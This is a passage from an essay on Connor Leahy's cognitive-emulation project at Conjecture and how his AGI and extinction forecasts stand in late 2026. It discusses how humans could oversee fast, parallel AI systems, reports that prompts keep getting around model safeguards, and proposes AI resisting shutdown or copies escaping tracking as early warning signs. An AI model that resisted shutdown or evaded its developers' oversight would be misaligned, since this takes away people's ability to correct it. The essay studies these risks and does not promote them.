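A club chess player raised a more basic problem. He calculated a few moves ahead, but no deeper than he had as a beginner, and he'd heard that grandmasters didn't go much deeper. Most of his skill was an intuition for good moves that he couldn't explain to others, and AlphaZero seemed to him to play the same way. If he's right, a system that plays chess well the way humans do will contain a great deal of Magic. Conjecture agreed that much of human intuition counts as Magic, so it would have to choose between copying how people actually think and copying the tidier account they give afterwards.

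The language models inside a CoEm raise a similar difficulty. They learn from human writing, which mostly records the results of thinking, and a model can learn to predict those results through a quite different process. Leahy didn't think training on human text made a model human-like. In February 2023 he told TIME that these systems were not becoming less alien as they grew more powerful, and that their makers were putting a smiley-face mask on them. A CoEm's human-like reasoning would therefore have to come from how its parts fit together, with each model doing only a small job, and smaller jobs mean somebody has to specify more steps.

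Even a system that did think like a person might not be safe. A commenter who had heard about the plan from someone at Conjecture asked how the company meant to use such systems. The commenter argued that running one human-level system at human speed is much like hiring somebody, but running a thousand at a thousand times human speed produces a million years of work every year, and their makers would have to align the whole arrangement. This seems the hardest objection to answer, because one extra worker wouldn't speed up alignment research "vastly", as Conjecture wanted CoEms to do.

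Another commenter, who had a neuroscience background, replied that developers could control a CoEm much better than an employer controls a person, because they could edit its connections, wipe its memory and run it through the same test thousands of times. That is an advantage, but somebody still has to read the results. CoEm was supposed to be safe because people could check the systems' reasoning, and they can check less of it as the systems work faster.

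Other researchers would also have found the work hard to use. One reader said the announcement had massively lowered their expectations of Conjecture, because a small organisation does the most good by producing things others can adopt, such as its earlier interpretability research. CoEm was so separate from everyone else's work that it would be useful only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful. Someone else liked this, since researchers tend to neglect ideas that will probably fail but would matter a lot if they worked. That is a fair reason to try such an idea, but if it fails, the work is more useful to others when its results are public.

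### The June 2023 critique

Criticism soon extended to Conjecture itself and its chief executive. In June 2023 two anonymous writers published *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible. One was a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience, and the other was a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. They said signing their names would be professionally unwise, and warned readers not to assume they were unbiased.

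They questioned whether Leahy told different people different things. They said they had heard credible complaints about Conjecture's dealings with funders. They also said that one experienced safety researcher remembered Leahy saying he would tell investors the company was very interested in making products, when its main focus was safety. They noted that Leahy had two years of professional machine-learning experience, and thought that Refine, Conjecture's 2022 programme for training independent researchers, had apparently missed its goals.

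A commenter thought the critics had no basis for assuming that Conjecture's investors didn't share its aims. The commenter hadn't spoken to the investors either, but had asked current and former employees. Another participant replied that it was reasonable to assume venture capitalists want profits, and that if the employees said otherwise, somebody was probably mistaken. The story about the investors is weak evidence about Leahy's honesty, because it's one unnamed person's memory, relayed by two more unnamed people. But Conjecture was a for-profit company with a safety mission, and investors had good reason to ask whether profit or safety would come first.

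### From cognitive emulation to "cognitive software"

Conjecture increasingly argued that its product and its safety work were the same thing. Its web page *Cognitive Emulation* proposed automating office workflows with "reliable AI macros", using language models sparingly and moving on to harder workflows over time. In *2 Years*, Leahy (2024) said the company had grown from seven people to twenty, built language models, done research and advised politicians.

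Leahy and Alfour (2024) published the fullest plan that December in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, which described their work for 2025 and beyond. They used "cognitive software" to mean programs for the sort of job you could write on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern. They retold a former Oracle employee's story about the company's database, whose code was so tangled that changing one line meant running millions of tests. They thought AI was worse, because developers can't test the parts of a neural network separately.

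| Phase | Plan | State in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tactics, a platform for writing and running programs that use language models | Open to alpha testers |
| 2 | CTAC, a programming language with language models built in | "Early proof of concept" |
| 3 | Combining many small programs into a large system people can still understand | Some debugging tools, not yet released |
| 4 | Teaching a model chosen facts and checking what it learns from them | Internal research |
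| 5 | Cognitive emulation | Some work done, details left for later |

The third phase drew on Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing short programs that later programs can reuse. GPT-4 acts in the game only through these programs, so people can read the skills it has learned. Leahy and Alfour admired this, but noticed that Voyager's sensible early programs, such as one for making a chest, were followed by clumsy ones with names like "mineFiveCoalOresV2.js". Conjecture hadn't yet shown how to keep individually readable programs from adding up to a mess.

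For the fourth phase, Leahy and Alfour imagined an "empty" language model that had learned patterns but no facts. Developers could then add facts one at a time and check what the model concluded from each. Nobody knows everything an existing model has learned, and the two thought it was probably hopeless to try to work it out afterwards. An empty model would avoid this problem, but it was too expensive for Conjecture to build, so the company worked on adding knowledge to existing models instead. Leahy and Alfour reported "significant progress" on this but gave no figures.

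The software users could try was much more modest. The roadmap's sample program for Tactics was a single line that prompted a language model for a random fluffy mammal. Tactics conveniently turned that line into a service other software could use, but the entire task still went to one opaque model. Later that month Conjecture published tutorials for a simple text game and a copy of Infinite Craft, a browser game about combining words.

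No one has published a test of cognitive emulation itself. Conjecture could have given a CoEm and an ordinary model the same tasks, listed in advance what the CoEm could not do, and invited outsiders to prove the list wrong. That would have shown how much ability people had to give up for predictable limits, and whether the limits held. Without such a test, the company's fate is weak evidence about whether the idea could work.

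Leahy's view of when such work would be useful also changed. In 2023 Conjecture hoped CoEm would help end the period of greatest danger, but the 2024 roadmap assumed that humanity would first choose not to go straight for superintelligence. He later said on The Jim Rutt Show that "most technical AI safety work makes sense after a ban." In March 2026 he published "Conjecture: A Retrospective" on his personal website, announcing that the project was ending and that he was joining ControlAI, which he had previously advised.

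## How do the predictions stand in December 2026?

None of the deadlines Leahy attached to his probabilities for AGI has passed. The 30% he gave in January 2023 was for the next four or five years, a period that ends between January 2027 and January 2028. His even-odds dates are 2030 and 2035. Most of the claims already tested are about other things, such as which companies would lead and how fast models would improve. In the table, "open" means the deadline or event still lies ahead, and "untestable" means people couldn't agree on what would settle the claim.

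| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within five years is likely enough to plan around (2022) | Open | Runs to about 2027 |
| Alignment probably not solved in those five years (2022) | Open | On course to hold |
| 30% chance of strict AGI in four or five years | Open | Runs to January 2027 or January 2028 |
| 50% by 2030 or 2035; 99% by 2100 | Open | Dates still ahead |
| 1% that AGI already existed unnoticed | Untestable | Nobody can rule it out |
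| GPT-3 is loose AGI | Untestable | Depends on what "any task" means |
| Extinction is the default if nothing changes | Untestable | No date, and something always changes |
| Too late once AI can do real science | Untestable as worded | No quick catastrophe so far |
| World ends before 10% of cars are autonomous | Open | Neither has happened |
| Good AI papers before dishwasher robots | Probably met | Depends on what counts as a working robot |
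| 70–80% that OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic gets there first | Open | All three are at the front |
| Chinese companies won't catch up soon | Met | They trail by months |
| Each two years bring at least as much progress as the last | Met for the first period | He chose no measure |
| Death, a slowdown or partly controllable powerful systems by about 2025 | Failed on the natural reading | None had clearly happened |
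| A powerful unaligned agent kills everyone within a few years | Open | Nobody has clearly built one |

### What one outcome can prove

The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose a sceptic had given AGI a 5% chance over the same period as Leahy's 30%.

| Forecast | AGI arrives in time | AGI doesn't arrive in time |
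|---|---|---|
| Leahy, 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Sceptic, 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |

Leahy's forecast scores much better than the sceptic's if AGI arrives, and slightly worse if it doesn't. That is reasonable, because Leahy thought AGI six times as likely as the sceptic did, so its arrival would be fairly strong evidence for his view. Its absence would be only weak evidence for the sceptic's view, since Leahy gave that outcome 70% and the sceptic gave it 95%. Even if 30% was exactly the right probability for AGI, the sceptic would still get the better score seven times out of ten.

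AGI's arrival wouldn't show that 30% was the right probability either. Someone who had said 90% would get a Brier score of 0.01, much better than Leahy's. His forecasts for 2030 and 2035 add little independent evidence, because AGI in 2027 would settle both.

### Has strict AGI already arrived?

Leahy's strict definition of AGI requires a system that could invent AlphaFold for itself, and AI came much closer to this in the autumn of 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next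 day that every step was valid.

In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

The 3-SAT result is better evidence of strict AGI than the Riemann proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search for that proof from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude was an extraordinary collaborator there, but with 3-SAT a model came up with the new method itself. Still, besides finding a clever method, AlphaFold's makers had to assemble data, compare designs, notice what was failing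 and keep going for years.

Models are still weaker at that sort of work. Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). The models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. At Google DeepMind, AI writes most of the production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026).

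Strict AGI has therefore probably not arrived, although a reasonable person could argue that the 3-SAT algorithm is enough. In June 2025 Leahy described AGI more broadly to Nate Hagens, host of the podcast The Great Simplification, as a system that could do any intellectual task a person can do on a computer, at least as well and in a similar time. Epoch AI's results show that current models fall short of that. But the 2023 forecast should be scored on the 2023 definition, since a later, harder one could make a correct forecast count as wrong.

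### What would "too late" mean?

Leahy said in April 2023 that it would be too late once AI could do real science, and the 3-SAT result suggests that AI has reached that point. He could reply that mathematics isn't quite science, but inventing an important algorithm seems close enough. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

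If "too late" means everyone dies soon afterwards, the evidence so far counts against the claim. It isn't refuted, because Leahy allowed for a little time and these results are only a few weeks old. But he can't easily explain people's survival by saying somebody aligned the systems first, because he doesn't think anyone has. In Everlast AI's *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM*, a German interview probably from mid-2026, he said that safety was making no progress.

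"Too late" could also mean that humans have lost the ability to change course, even if nobody has noticed. Leahy told Everlast AI that this point would come well before everyone died, and that the deaths might follow one year later or twenty. On this reading, ordinary life in 2026 isn't evidence against him, and only later events could show that he was wrong. If people in 2040 can still switch AI systems off, or have agreed to stop building more powerful ones, then 2026 wasn't too late.

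Leahy no longer seems to accept the strong form of the April claim. When the German interviewer asked about pausing AI at its current level, Leahy first put the chance that it was already too late at 30–40%, then lowered it to 10–20%. He gave that answer before the autumn's results, but his campaign for a ban also depends on there being time left.

### Progress and the missed 2025 deadline

One way to check Leahy's June 2023 prediction about progress in each two-year period is to measure the length of tasks that AI can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found that the length of software task a model could finish half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At a steady rate, that is roughly an elevenfold increase every two years, which meets Leahy's standard of "at least as much". Models now often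 finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The prediction has done well, though other measures could show progress slowing.

In the same interview, he predicted death, a slowdown or a partly controllable system, and this forecast did badly. By mid-2025 people were alive, companies were still racing and governments had not taken over, which left only the third possibility. The chatbots of 2025 fit part of his description because they mostly did what users asked. But he had said that such a system would kill everyone if it leaked onto the internet, and by then companies had deliberately published the weights of many capable models.

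Leahy's doubts about safety methods have held up better. As he expected, cognitive emulation wasn't ready in time. He also said interpretability wouldn't advance as fast as the models, and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The team's newer tools help to monitor models but aren't reliable enough to be the main defence. RLHF and its successors still fail Leahy's test, since people keep finding prompts that get around a model's safeguards. These shortcomings don't settle whether AI will prove fatal.

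### Labs, cars and dishwashers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the three companies Leahy thought most likely to build AGI first, now make the strongest public models. He also correctly predicted that Anthropic would catch up with GPT-4. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

Leahy was wrong to doubt Google. In the Future of Life Institute's April 2023 episode, he called it so dysfunctional that it couldn't keep Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer who had left to found Character AI. Leahy thought that start-up was ahead of the technology giants. On the day the episode came out, Google announced that it was merging its own AI researchers with DeepMind. It brought Shazeer back in 2024, and in October 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first. Leahy had thought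 a lack of unwritten know-how would hold Google back, but people can take such know-how with them when they change jobs, and he had himself said that publishing and job moves spread ideas between companies.

His forecast about China was vague but reasonable. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models are some months behind the leaders, which is closer than "really far behind" suggests. Chips are still a weakness, as he predicted. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double if it loses access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

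The prediction about self-driving cars will stay open for a while. The world has roughly 1.5 billion motor vehicles, and Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had about 2,500 in late 2025. Even if driverless fleets were now a hundred times that size, they would make up less than 0.02% of the total. Car makers sell around 90 million vehicles a year, so even if every new one were self-driving from now on, reaching 10% of all vehicles would take over a year and a half.

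The prediction about household robots, which Leahy qualified with "probably", is harder to judge. In January 2026 the robotics company Figure showed a humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher without human control. If one demonstration counts, the robot and correct and interesting AI papers arrived at about the same time, and which came first depends on which early papers were interesting enough. The papers came first if the robot has to work in an ordinary home with unfamiliar dishes, which seems closer to what Docker was asking.

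### How his timeline compares with others

In 2023 Leahy expected AGI much sooner than most AI researchers. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them that autumn for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The researchers' combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task without help by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. Leahy gave AGI a 30% chance by about 2027 and a 50% chance by 2030 to 2035. The forecasts differ partly because the survey's definition, which covers "every possible task", is a harder standard than Leahy's, which was inventing AlphaFold.

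Forecasters and company heads were closer to Leahy's view. That spring, the Metaculus community's estimate was 2031. A comment under *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying in 2023 that within "two or three years" a model might seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. That is an easier test than Leahy's, and models have arguably passed it, but it shows that short timelines were not limited to people who wanted to stop AI.

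Some prominent forecasters now expect very powerful AI within about a year. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

These forecasts give a higher chance of AGI soon than Leahy's original numbers would today. If he had spread his 30% evenly over five years, about 23 percentage points would have fallen in the period that has now passed without strict AGI. That leaves 7 of the remaining 77 points, or a 9% chance of strict AGI before late January 2028. The AI Futures Project's range is about four to seven times as high, though its standard is probably harder to meet. If that range is right, Leahy's 2023 timeline was too cautious. But these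 are still forecasts, not outcomes, and many of the forecasters read the same arguments he did.

### Why extinction can't be scored like a date

Leahy has still not given a number for his p(doom). When Everlast AI's interviewer asked for his current one, he said that things looked very bad if people did nothing and that a lot could still be done. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the risk at more than 10% within a decade. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Leahy's "I expect us to die" implies a probability much higher than 10%, at least if nothing changes.

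The Brier score can't be used to settle who is right, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. If people survive, someone who gave extinction by 2036 a 90% chance will score 0.81, and someone who gave it 1% will score 0.0001. Lower scores are better, so the more optimistic forecaster will always win if people survive, even if the risk was very high and they were lucky.

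Surviving to 2036 would give everyone reason to doubt a forecaster who put the chance of catastrophe by then at 90%, but it would be only weak evidence against one who put it at 10% and so expected survival anyway. Leahy's forecast is harder to test because it applied only if nothing changed. A better test would be whether earlier, observable steps occur, such as AI systems resisting shutdown outside the laboratory or developers losing track of copies. Leahy would have to say beforehand which of these he expected and by when.

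### What Leahy has said since

Most of his more recent dates are hedged or come from other people. On The Great Simplification, he said that Nobel laureates and company heads expected AGI within a couple of years and that this "seems plausible". He expected superintelligence to follow quickly, because AI could do AI research without food or sleep and copy whatever it learned to every other instance. On 1 December 2025, in testimony recorded in the Canadian House of Commons' *Evidence* (2025), he said that leading scientists thought superintelligence could arrive by 2030 or sooner. In April 2026, he told a Canadian Senate committee that experts widely expected it within two to five years.

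In the German interview, Leahy said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that builds better AI in turn, would probably be the point of no return if it went as fast as he expected. He called this "quite possible within the next 18 months", but allowed that self-improvement might be slower, in which case it wouldn't be over yet. The interview's title, which translates roughly as "AI researcher sounds the ALARM: 'We have 18 months left!'", is more definite than what he said.

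An online transcript dates the interview to 1 October 2025, which can't be right, because Leahy talks about having closed Conjecture and joined ControlAI, which he announced in March 2026, and about Anthropic's Mythos model, which was in the news that April. If he was speaking between April and July 2026, the 18 months end between about October 2027 and January 2028, around when his original 30% window closes. The AI Futures Project also thinks AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. Such an AI could start the process Leahy fears, though its existence wouldn't show that the process is fast or impossible to stop.

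The catastrophe he describes has become more gradual. In June 2023 he described one powerful agent that might kill everyone within six months. In the Canadian Senate's *Evidence* (2026), he expects millions or billions of AI systems to compete for resources and political power, with humans losing out. He told Everlast AI that most things had gone roughly as he expected, but that he hadn't foreseen how many people would fall in love with chatbots or become delusional through talking to them.

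Leahy now spends his time trying to get governments to act. He testified to the House of Commons with Gabriel Alfour while still running Conjecture, and compared the task to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, in which countries agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He asked Canada to recognise superintelligence as an extinction risk, negotiate an international ban and prevent anyone from developing it on Canadian soil. The two men said they enjoyed many existing AI applications and didn't want to halt all AI.

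By the time Leahy spoke to the Senate committee, he was ControlAI's US director, working mainly in Washington. He kept his first two requests but replaced the domestic ban with monitoring and plans for possible scenarios. A senator asked what Canada could do if companies moved to a country that didn't care. Leahy said countries should reserve the right to defend themselves, as they would against weapons of mass destruction. Another senator said she didn't believe in the "Butlerian Jihad", the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and put her questions to the other witness.

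He has also made the argument to less specialised audiences. On Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, he spent much of the conversation on why his friends don't have children, then turned to companies that build systems they don't know how to control. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls on Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligent AI, with countries able to check each other's compliance. Its supporters include several Canadian MPs and senators, one of whom signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois's MPs.
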